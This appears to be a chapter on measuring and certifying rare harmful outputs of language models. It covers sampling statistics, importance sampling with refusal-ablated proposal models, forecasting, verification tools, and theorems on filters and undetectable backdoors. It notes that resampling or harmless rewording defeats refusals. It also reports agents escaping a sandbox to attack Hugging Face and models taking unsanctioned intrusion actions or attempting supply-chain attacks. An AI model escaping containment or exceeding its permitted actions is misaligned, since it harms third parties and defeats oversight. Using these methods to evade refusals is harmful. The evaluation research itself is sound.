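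If exactly one agent is bad, the two good agents have to recognize each other's proposals as good. If they can't, and the system picks a proposal at random, the failure rate is back to about 1 percent. Recognizing good proposals is difficult in open-ended tasks. For example, if each agent picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one, a vote that counts identical answers can't identify the bad one. The good agents must also be about as capable as the bad one, or it may persuade them to accept a subtly harmful action. In a longer task, the agents need a shared plan that the others can continue if one fails.

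The Towers of Hanoi experiment comes close to reliability amplification for steps with a single right answer. There is no comparable result for tasks with many acceptable answers.

Security amplification was meant for an agent that behaves well on most inputs but fails on a few, such as the 200 questions in the example. Voting doesn't help on those few, so Christiano proposed splitting each input into pieces so simple that no agent sees a dangerous one. A long, clever argument might mislead one agent, for instance, but ten agents that each read one sentence never see the whole argument. If the agents are safe on all simple inputs, an attack on the group has to be more complicated than an attack on one agent. Building groups out of groups would raise the required complexity further, until no attacker could find an input that works.

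The plan needs a definition of complexity, a way to split every complex input into simpler ones, and an argument that the group behaves well whenever its members do. Critics especially doubted the last part. A scheme flexible enough to handle any task can also carry out a harmful computation, with each agent doing one innocent-looking step. If a developer trains a single faster model to imitate the group, as Christiano intended, the new model may have weaknesses of its own.

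For linear functions and polynomials, self-correction achieves a similar goal by replacing the chosen input with random ones. For language models, security amplification is still only a proposal, and researchers now rarely discuss it under that name.

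## One prompt, many samples: estimating rare harmful outputs

A majority vote hides a language model's occasional bad answers, but someone who wants a harmful answer needs only one. If a model refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times out of 10,000, a user can keep sending the same text until the model complies.

Let p be the per-prompt failure probability, here the chance that one sampled reply to a fixed prompt is harmful. The replies are independent, so k of them are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and:

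Pr [ at least one harmful reply in k tries ] = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Tries | p = 1 in 100 | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 63% |

Most safety tests collect one reply per prompt, or a handful, and can't distinguish these three columns.

### What a clean record proves

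Suppose a developer samples n replies to a prompt and all of them are harmless. How large could p still be? A clean record has probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as p grows. Setting it equal to 5 percent and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

largest p consistent with n clean samples, at 95 percent confidence ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 harmless replies, p could still be as high as 0.0003, or 300 harmful replies per million uses of that prompt. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer needs three million harmless replies to that prompt.

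Like Rabin's error bound, the 95 percent is a property of the test, not of any particular prompt. If a developer samples 10,000 replies to each of 1,000 prompts, and each prompt has a p of 0.0003, about 50 of the prompts will produce no harmful replies.

The same rule applies to prompts drawn at random from a log, with one reply each, but it then gives an upper bound only on the average failure probability for that traffic.

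### Ten thousand replies to the same request

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark to five fairly small open models that their developers had trained to refuse such requests. The requests included no tricks for getting around refusals. For each request, they collected one "greedy" reply, in which the model always takes the most probable token, and 10,000 replies sampled from the model's token probabilities. A separate judge model scored each reply between 0 and 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

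| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With more samples per request, the number of requests that drew a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5 to about 232. The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more once samples per request passed about 1,000.

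The two columns differ in the sampling method as well as the number of replies. Under greedy decoding, resending a request produces the same reply. An operator who switched Llama-3.1-8B to greedy decoding would have five requests that always get a harmful reply instead of 232 that sometimes do. That might be better against users who only resend the same request, but it doesn't help against users who change the wording.

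Counting requests with at least one harmful reply also makes the result sensitive to the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63 percent of requests, even for a perfectly safe model. The judge's false alarms on Olmo's replies must be much rarer than that, since it flagged no replies to 82 percent of requests. False alarms could be more common for a model that often half-complies, because its replies are harder to classify as harmful or harmless.

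### Sampling from a worse model on purpose

Plain sampling is inefficient because most of the replies are refusals. To estimate p with a relative error of about 10 percent, a developer needs around 100 harmful replies, which takes a million samples if p is 0.0001. Importance sampling, an old method for estimating the probability of rare events, draws the replies from a different model that produces harmful replies more often, then corrects for the difference between the two models.

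Write P(y) for the probability that the model under test gives reply y, and let h(y) be 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if not. Then p is a sum over all possible replies:

p = Σ over y: P(y) × h(y)

Let Q(y) be the probability of the same reply under the second model, called the proposal model. Multiplying and dividing by Q(y) changes nothing:

p = Σ over y: Q(y) × [ P(y) / Q(y) ] × h(y)

This is an average over replies drawn from the proposal model Q, where each harmful reply has weight P(y)/Q(y) and each harmless one has weight zero. To estimate it, the developer samples replies from Q, adds up the weights of the harmful ones, and divides by the total number of samples. The estimate is correct on average for any proposal model that can produce every harmful reply the original can. The weights are easy to compute because the probability of a reply is the product of its token probabilities.

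In an idealized case, p = 0.0001 and the proposal model gives harmful replies 20 percent of the time, in the same relative proportions as the original model. Each harmful reply then has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. A set of 500 samples contains 100 harmful replies on average, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 8.9, so the estimate of p has a relative error of about 9 percent. Plain sampling would need about 1.25 million replies to be that accurate.

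Real proposal models don't keep the proportions the same, and this can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose the original model has two kinds of harmful reply, each with probability 0.00005. The proposal model gives the first kind almost 20 percent of the time but the second kind only once in 10,000. About 95 percent of the time, a run of 500 samples contains no reply of the second kind, and the estimate is near 0.00005, half the true value. In most of the other runs, one such reply appears with a weight of 0.5, and the estimate is about ten times the true value. The average over many runs still equals the true value, but a developer who does one run will probably get an estimate that is too low and looks precise.

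The proposal model therefore has to be worse than the original but otherwise as similar as possible. Angell and colleagues built theirs from the model under test by activation steering, which means changing the network's internal values as it runs. They compared those values on harmful and harmless requests, found a direction associated with refusing, and partly removed it. Two further adjustments keep the weights from varying too much:

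- At each token, the proposal blends the steered model's probabilities with the original's, so that it can still write any reply that the original can.
- After the first few tokens, it can switch back to the original model. From then on the two probabilities are equal and cancel in the weight.

Stronger steering produces harmful replies more often, but those replies are less like the ones the original model would write. The settings were chosen in a trial run on a tenth of the requests, and the same proposal model was then used for all of them.

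### The measured saving, and what nobody could check

On their benchmarks, Angell and colleagues matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also used harmless but leading prompts to estimate how often two models flattered the user or made things up. On these prompts, importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behavior.

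A factor of 10 to 20 is far below the 2,500 of the idealized case. Uneven weights probably explain part of the difference. Comparing 500 or 1,000 weighted samples with 10,000 plain ones also limited the figure. Even an ideal proposal model reduces the number of samples needed by less when failures are more common. At p = 0.01, one with the same 20 percent failure rate would reduce it by a factor of about 25.

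The estimates that matter most are the hardest to confirm. If 10 of 10,000 plain samples are harmful, the 95 percent confidence interval for p runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0018, so the reference values are rough. Angell and colleagues compared only the requests for which plain sampling found at least one harmful reply, about 56 of the 313 for Olmo-3-7B. An estimate like 5 in a trillion can't be checked directly, since it would take about 200 billion replies to expect even one failure.

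The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to a closed commercial model. Because p is the probability that the judge objects, a capable model that misbehaved in ways the judge misses would get a misleadingly low estimate, however many samples were drawn. The experiments covered only single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering. Longer conversations would also need a simulated user.

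### Markov chains in place of a second model

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, reach rare replies to a fixed prompt without building a proposal model. They borrow a technique from statistical physics that wanders through the space of replies by small edits. It uses a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current state:

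1. Start with any reply from the model.
2. Cut it at a random point and let the model write a new ending.
3. Score the new reply for the property of interest. Accept it if the score went up. If the score went down, accept it with a probability that shrinks exponentially with the drop, and otherwise keep the old reply.
4. Repeat many times.

In the long run, the chain visits each reply y with a frequency proportional to P(y) × e^(λ × score), where λ sets how strongly the chain favors high scores. With λ = 2.3, one extra point of score makes a reply about ten times as common. The developer knows the factor e^(λ × score) and can divide it out, as in importance sampling. This leaves one unknown constant for each λ, which the developer can estimate by combining chains with different values of λ.

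Dorman and colleagues tested this on TinyStories-8M, a tiny model trained on children's stories. They measured how hard its stories were to read and how much probability the model assigned them, not whether they were harmful. With about 400 million generated tokens, the chains estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than plain sampling could with the same number. Some of the hardest stories to read were one syllable repeated dozens of times, to which the model assigned quite a high probability. Doubling the length of the chains changed some of the smallest estimates by nearly their own size, so those estimates are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best.

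This approach needs only the model's replies, so it could in principle work on closed models. But the chain needs a score that rises gradually toward the rare event. Judges usually give nearly every reply a harm score of zero, so a chain that starts among refusals would have no differences in score to guide it. Applying the method to harm would require a smoother score that still tracks harm well, and the stories experiment doesn't show how to design one.

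### The same request in other words

All these methods estimate p for one exact string of text. Angell and colleagues also measured how much p changes when the same request is worded differently. They had another language model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, with instructions to paraphrase and not to attack, and estimated p for every version.

Harmless rewording often changed p by several orders of magnitude. In one case, Phi-4's estimated failure probability was 5 in a trillion for the original wording and 1.5 in a thousand for the worst of the 25 rewrites, about 300 million times as high. For another request, the same model's estimate rose from about one in a million to 19 percent.

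These are the worst of 25 versions, and the largest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high. Plain sampling confirmed the pattern, though. On a subset of 100 requests, the researchers drew 100 replies to the original wording and 100 to the rewrite with the highest estimate:

| Model | Harmful reply to the original | Harmful reply to the worst rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% of requests | 61% |
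| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

The chance that a model's own randomness produces a harmful reply can depend heavily on how the request is worded. By these estimates, a user who sent the first request to Phi-4 a million times in its original wording would have about a 1 in 200,000 chance of getting at least one harmful reply, while a user who sent the worst rewrite a thousand times would have a 78 percent chance. Testing the original wording more thoroughly would only confirm that this wording is safe.

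Randomized smoothing avoids this problem for images because the added noise forces neighboring images to have similar probabilities. A language model's token sampling doesn't constrain neighboring prompts in this way. An accurate p for one prompt is therefore weak evidence about p for the next, and bounding p for all prompts would require another method.

It also suggests a more efficient way to attack. Many programs that search for harmful prompts try each candidate only once. Angell and colleagues point out that when finding new candidates takes a lot of work, sampling each one repeatedly could succeed with fewer of them.

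### When only the input is random

In earlier work, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) removes the model's own randomness by always taking the most probable token, and draws the prompt at random. It estimates the share of prompts that trigger a given output, weighted by how often each prompt occurs. The input-by-coin table then has a single column, and the probability is taken over the inputs in that column.

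Their models had only one, two or four layers. The prompts were strings of independently drawn tokens, such as random English words or random hexadecimal characters, and the rare output was one particular next token. They ran about 4.3 billion random prompts to find tokens whose true probability lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method then got only 65,536 runs of the model, too few to rely on seeing such a token by chance.

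One family of methods applied importance sampling to prompts, drawing more of those that make the target token likely. The other recorded the network's final internal values for many ordinary prompts, without searching for ones that trigger the output. It split each record into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second. This turns n records into n² artificial ones, which reach much further into the tail. The recombination is valid only if the two parts are independent, which being uncorrelated doesn't guarantee.

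Importance sampling gave the better estimates, and both families beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still consider the second family worth pursuing, for a good reason. If a model computed the hash function SHA-256, nobody could find an input that produces a chosen output, so every method based on search would return zero. But treating the output as random gives an estimate of about 2⁻²⁵⁶ for that output's probability. A model with a well-hidden trigger might present the same difficulty.

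Later work found the search methods less reliable than they first seemed. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates, including those of exactly zero, using a correction fitted to the known true probabilities. This correction can't be fitted in a real deployment, where the true probabilities are unknown. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) scored the raw estimates on the same task, and the search methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The recombination method never returned zero, but it tended to overestimate.

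Parulekar and Liu propose a third method, which breaks one rare event into a chain of common ones. From a population of internal states, it keeps those that come closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats the process with a stricter threshold. If half the population passes at each stage, thirty stages reach a probability of 0.5³⁰, or about one in a billion. The copies are drawn from a formula fitted to the internal states, so errors in that formula carry over to the estimate. This method was the most accurate, or close to it, when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the recombination method did better, but only because it tends to overestimate.

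### Forecasting for prompts nobody has tested

A service might test 1,000 prompts and then receive a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict the highest p among the million from the p of each tested prompt. Their method comes from extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records.

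The largest of many independent draws tends to follow one of three families of distributions, whatever the individual draws look like, provided some fairly general conditions hold. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel family, for a transformed version of p, the score s = −ln(−ln p). The share of prompts above a given score then falls exponentially in the tail, so its logarithm is a straight line:

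ln( share of prompts with a score above s ) ≈ b − a × s

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. To estimate the score of the worst of n prompts, they set the share to 1/n and solve for s, which gives s = (ln n + b)/a.

In terms of p, this means that the logarithm of the worst p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst p is about 10⁻⁸ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁶ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and the forecast keeps shrinking it by a quarter:

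| Number of prompts | Worst p | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 340 | forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. Sampling enough replies to every prompt would have taken too much compute, so they mostly computed the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which requires only a single pass through the model. Across all their settings, the forecasts of the worst p were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They highlight the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, of which 86 percent were within a factor of ten. The forecasts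 were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method, which matters because a low forecast makes a model seem safer than it is.

Looking only for a fixed sentence misses replies that give the same information in other words. So in a smaller experiment, they sampled at least 100 real replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. These forecasts were closer, typically within a factor of 1.5, and were right about whether the worst p would exceed one half 75 percent of the time.

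Jones and colleagues can also combine the risk across all prompts. If each of n prompts gets one reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). They found that this chance can be high even when no single prompt has a high p, so looking for one dangerous prompt isn't always enough.

These estimates depend on the test prompts and the later prompts being independent draws from the same distribution. Conformal filters need much the same assumption, and an attacker who adapts to the model's answers violates it in both cases. Jones and colleagues restrict their claim to attackers who don't adapt, and leave shifts in the distribution to future work. Even without an attacker, ten data points are few and may not reveal an important feature of the tail. If one prompt in a million contains a trigger phrase that makes the model fail every time, a thousand ordinary prompts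 will most likely look the same as they would without the trigger. The tests cover at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, so forecasts for billions of prompts extrapolate beyond what was tested.

Estimates of p that take less compute would make such forecasts more realistic, since they could replace the fixed sentence. Angell and colleagues made a limited test of this with their 7,725 reworded requests. They used 30 percent of the requests to predict how likely the rest were to include at least one with p above various thresholds, and the predictions were close. For instance, if p exceeds a threshold for 1 percent of prompts, 300 new prompts include at least one above it with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. The split was random, so rewordings of the same request fell on both sides, which made the test easier than predicting the risk of new requests.

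### Repeated runs of frontier models

Published counts for the strongest models come from far fewer runs, and those runs often differ in more than their random sampling. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models in cyber ranges, simulated networks that an AI agent tries to break into. In one 2026 exercise, it ran seven models on two ranges, 122 times in total. According to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models, AISI found that Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network. The agents had live internet access, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block cyber requests.

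Dividing 2 by 122 does not give Sol's failure rate. The 122 runs include six other models and different ranges, and the two actions may have occurred in the same run. Estimating a per-prompt rate would take many runs of Sol on one range with identical instructions.

AISI has also repeated a single task. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step intrusion into a company network in 2 of 10 attempts. The test measures ability rather than misbehavior, but the same statistics apply. With so few attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 3 to 56 percent. An attacker with ten more attempts would have between a 22 percent and a nearly 100 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

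OpenAI's largest published count comes from many different tasks rather than repeated samples of one prompt. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation with more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags in 54,218 tasks for Astra and 73 for Sol. Astra's rate is about one flag per 1,600 tasks, averaged over OpenAI's mix of tasks.

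Rerunning each of the 34 flagged tasks a hundred times would help show whether a few tasks always fail or every task carries a small risk. Those 3,400 runs would produce about two flags if the risk is spread evenly, and 3,400 if the 34 tasks always fail.

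## Could a chatbot be certified for every prompt?

Sampling can bound how often a model fails on one prompt, or on average over prompts like last month's. To promise safety against attackers, a developer would need a stronger claim: no prompt makes this model give dangerous help, except with probability δ over its sampling. In symbols:

for all prompts x: Pr over token sampling [ the reply to x gives dangerous help ] ≤ δ

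This guarantee covers every input, like Rabin's bound for primality testing, and nobody has proved one for a general-purpose chatbot. A model that refuses every request meets it with δ = 0, so the developer also has to show that the model is useful. An average over ordinary prompts is enough to show usefulness.

### Counting the prompts

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens, so a billion tests would cover one in 10⁴⁹¹ of them. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but attackers use gibberish too. Even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰ sensible prompts.

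The number of possible prompts doesn't by itself rule out a proof, since Rabin's theorem covers infinitely many composites. But test results don't constrain behavior on untested prompts, so a network could pass a billion tests and still fail every time on some other prompt.

A developer might try to use the randomness of training instead. But the weights stay fixed after training, so a useful bound would have to cover all prompts at once. If each prompt has a chance of at most η (eta) of ending up with a bad model, the union bound adds these chances together:

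Pr over training [ some prompt fails ] ≤ 10⁵⁰⁰ × η

If η is one in a thousand, up to 10⁴⁹⁷ prompts could fail on average. To keep the chance that at least one prompt fails below 1 percent, η would have to be below 10⁻⁵⁰².

Voting could in principle reach even that figure. Suppose a filter decides whether to answer a prompt, and for every prompt, a newly trained filter is wrong with probability at most 10 percent. By the bound for majority votes, the vote of 2,263 independently trained filters would be wrong on a given prompt with probability below 10⁻⁵⁰². With 99 percent probability, the vote would then be right on every 100-token prompt, even if the developer published all the weights. For prompts of 100,000 tokens, the same argument requires over two million filters.

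The weak point is the 10 percent bound. Nobody can prove such a bound for every prompt, and it is probably false for some, because networks trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes.

### Sound bounds for one prompt

For a single prompt, a program can sometimes prove limits on the failure probability without relying on sampling luck. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, do this by exploring the tree of possible replies, in which each branch is a token. The program repeats three steps:

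1. Pick the most probable piece of text that it has not yet settled.
2. If the text is a complete reply, ask a fixed checker whether it is acceptable. Otherwise run the model once to get the probabilities of all possible next tokens.
3. Update the totals for acceptable, unacceptable and unsettled text.

If acceptable replies account for 70 percent of the probability so far and unacceptable ones for 5 percent, the remaining 25 percent could be either. The failure probability is certain to be between 5 and 30 percent. More steps can only narrow this range, so the operator can stop at any time.

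Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for leaked private data, insecure code and toxic text. With the same budget, their program proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts to be risky as a sampling method did.

Proving that a prompt is safe is much harder, because the program has to check replies that together account for nearly all of the probability. If the most likely token has a 90 percent chance at each of 100 steps, the most likely reply has a probability of about 1 in 38,000. To prove a failure probability below one in a million, the program would then have to check far more than 38,000 complete replies.

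*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) proves only lower bounds on the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to a prompt. The method searches for harmful replies first, guided by a direction in the network's internal values that is associated with harm, and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. If the direction is a poor guide, the bound is weaker but still true, whereas an importance-sampling estimate can be badly wrong if its proposal model is poor. But a lower bound can only show that a prompt is dangerous, not that it is safe.

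To assess many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues drew adversarial instructions at random from a fixed distribution and checked each one. For every model and task, they found with 95 percent confidence that at least 42 percent of the instructions in that distribution were risky. The guarantee is again distributional, although each check is a proof.

### Exhaustive verification of small networks

Some programs can prove a property of a neural network for every input in a region, even if the region contains infinitely many points. They calculate how large or small each internal value can get, layer by layer.

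A small example is a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons that compute a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and an output of a + b. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so adding the two maximums proves only that the output is at most 2. To prove that it never exceeds 1, the program splits the input range at zero. When x ≥ 0, b is zero and a is at most 1. When x < 0, a is zero and b is at most 1. The output is therefore at most 1 over the whole range.

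This strategy is called branch and bound. Splitting on n such neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, so the best tools use tighter bounds to avoid most of the splits.

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, tests these tools. It had eight teams in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list thirteen tools for the next round. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. These are some of the networks:

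| Network | Parameters | Inputs covered by each problem |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | every state in a bounded space with 2 to 6 dimensions |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | ranges of 5 measurements |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | a box around rewordings of one sentence |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | changes of up to 1/255 in each color value of one picture |
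| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | changes to between one and all 150,528 values of one picture |

The proofs that cover a whole input space are for networks with a handful of inputs. For the larger networks, each problem concerns small changes to one picture, similar to those a smoothing certificate covers, but no sampling is involved. The vision transformers have two or three layers, and their designers simplified them to make verification easier. A language model with a billion parameters is more than 13,000 times as large as these transformers.

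The sentence classifiers are closest to a chatbot's task. One tries to recognize when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The proof covers the small classifier that reads these lists, but not the language model that produces them. It applies only to lists inside a box drawn around those for some machine-made rewordings, and a new rewording can fall outside that box.

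The tools can be wrong. Eight of the thirteen gave at least one incorrect answer or claimed a counterexample without supplying it. Many tools also analyze the network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but it runs with rounded ones. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like the tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

Progress may speed up. Anthropic's Claude, mostly the Opus 4.8 model, wrote the second-place tool, Vibecheck, which took two months to build. The team behind another entrant, NeuralSAT, has begun work on methods for large GPT-style models. But even with better tools, researchers would still have to specify a property to prove, and robustness to small changes in one picture has no obvious counterpart that covers all prompts.

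### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Understanding how a network works can make a proof about it much shorter. Gross and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using one-layer transformers that pick the largest number from a short list.

There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, and running the network on all of them is a valid but long proof. Such a network can find the largest number by attending mostly to it and copying it to the output. A proof can use this explanation by checking how much more attention the larger number gets in each of the 64² = 4,096 pairs, and how reliably the network copies each number. It must then bound the effects of everything in the weights that the explanation leaves out.

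Gross and colleagues found that more understanding gave shorter proofs and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was what they call structureless errors, small deviations with no pattern that a proof could use. If 10,000 deviations can each change the result by 0.01, a worst-case proof has to allow for a total change of 100, even though the total is typically around 1 if their signs are unrelated. These worst-case allowances compound as the calculation goes on.

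*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) reports that Wu and others used the method in 2024 and Jaburi and others in 2025. The paper describes the method as bounding a model's accuracy over a distribution of inputs, so the result is usually an average. An average failure probability can imply a useful bound for every prompt, but only if it is extraordinarily small. With 10⁵⁰⁰ equally likely prompts, it would have to be at most 10⁻⁵⁰⁶ to guarantee a failure probability of at most one in a million on each.

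### Estimates in place of proofs

One response to structureless errors is to stop assuming the worst about them. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, studies ways to estimate a network's behavior from its weights by treating quantities as unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Wu and Hilton's work on rare outputs is part of this program.

Suppose a neuron computes max(0, z), where z follows the standard normal distribution. Its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, which we can calculate without sampling. *Mechanistic estimation* extends such calculations through many layers. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does this for simple layered networks with random weights.

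No one yet knows whether these estimates can match sampling for very deep networks, even with random weights. Trained networks are harder because training creates patterns that random weights lack. Networks designed by an adversary are also harder. The paper suggests that for both, the method will probably need access to the training process as well as the finished weights. The method also needs a way to handle inputs that are available only as a collection of examples, as real prompts are.

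Even a successful method of this kind would only estimate an average. It could reveal risks that testing misses, but an attacker could still look for a prompt on which quantities the method treats as unrelated combine to cause a failure.

### Proving claims about consequences

In May 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed a more ambitious plan in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system's actions meet the specification. The system could supply a new proof with each action, so nobody would have to analyze its weights.

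Small examples already exist in control engineering. Some VNN-COMP problems combine a controller with equations for the machine it steers, and the task is to determine whether the machine stays safe from every starting state. In one problem, another small neural network approximates the motion of a drone. The proof therefore applies to the approximation, and a real drone may behave differently.

Critics of the plan, such as Andrew Dickson, argue that this gap becomes unmanageable for biology or society, where nobody has accurate enough equations or data. Supporters reply that a world model can be cautious instead of exact, that the guarantees can be probabilistic, and that narrow engineering problems would come first. These replies are reasonable for a power grid, but a chatbot's effects depend on what people do with the text they read, and it is hard to see what a chatbot would be allowed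 to say under a cautious model of their behavior.

Bengio and colleagues later proposed "Scientist AIs", systems that explain the world without pursuing goals and could check the actions of other AI systems. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) objects that there is little reason to use an untrusted system if its checker has to be as intelligent as it is. This objection is weaker where answers are hard to find but easy to check, as with many mathematical proofs.

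### Limits on what an output can do

A developer can get a guarantee for every prompt today by restricting the outputs. A customer-service bot that only selects from 1,000 approved replies, all of which lawyers can read, can never produce an unapproved one, whatever its weights or the user's prompt. A developer can also use a program to block any output that is not a valid database query, or run an agent on a computer with no network connection.

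Such a guarantee certifies the wrapper, the ordinary software around the model. Engineers know how to analyze this kind of software, and they have proved a small operating-system kernel correct, given some assumptions about the hardware. Proving the wrapper correct doesn't get harder when the model grows, but the wrapper has to withstand a more capable system that may look for its flaws.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

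Wrappers work best against harmful actions. They can't do much about harmful information if the chatbot can write freely, because a person can act on what it writes. The bot with 1,000 approved replies is safe because it can't say anything new, but each restriction on the text also removes useful answers.

### What the impossibility results leave open

Several theorems limit what a certificate or a filter could achieve, but they leave important cases open.

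**Behavior with nonzero probability.** In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), Wolf and colleagues assume that a model is a mixture of components and that one of them behaves badly in a recognizable way. They prove that if that component has any weight, some prompt makes the bad behavior very likely. The theorem doesn't cover a model from which training has removed the component entirely. If the weight is small, the prompt may have to be long, so limiting prompt length could help. The theorem doesn't establish whether real models are mixtures of this kind.

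**Prompt filters.** Ball and colleagues assume the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. They prove that for any varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. This doesn't rule out filters that are as slow as the model, use its internal workings, or reject many innocent prompts. The theorem also concerns a specially built model, which Ball and colleagues admit is contrived. But they point out that flaws in cryptographic systems have often looked contrived until someone exploited them. In 2016, a thief used one such flaw to steal more than $60 million from Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network.

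**Output filters.** Under the same assumption, for every model there is a second model that runs about as fast, and a standard of harm, such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful answers from the first's harmless ones. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The result does not apply where harm is easy to check, or where a sound verifier accepts only answers that come with a proof.

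Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 2022 theorem that no efficient test can detect certain planted backdoors if standard cryptography is secure. Self-correction can still remove some of them.

The backdoor theorem also limits certification. If an efficient program that reads only the finished weights could certify honest models as free of bad inputs and reject those with undetectable backdoors, it would detect the backdoors, which the theorem rules out. Where the theorem applies, such a program must either certify some bad models or reject nearly all the good ones. An honest developer could avoid this problem by supplying a proof that the model has no bad inputs, perhaps using knowledge of the training run, because no valid proof exists for a model with a backdoor.

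These results show that certain general methods can't work for all models, but not that every useful chatbot must have a bad prompt. A successful certificate would therefore probably have to come from how the developer built the model.

### "Harmful" has no formal definition

All these methods require a precise statement of what they should prove, and no such statement exists for dangerous help. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, and that no program can decide in general whether code is secure. Their bounds are relative to the checker the operator chooses.

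If the checker is itself a neural network, the certified claim is that, for every prompt, the probability that the model writes text the checker flags is at most δ. Someone might prove that one day, but a model could satisfy it and still write harmful text that the checker misses.

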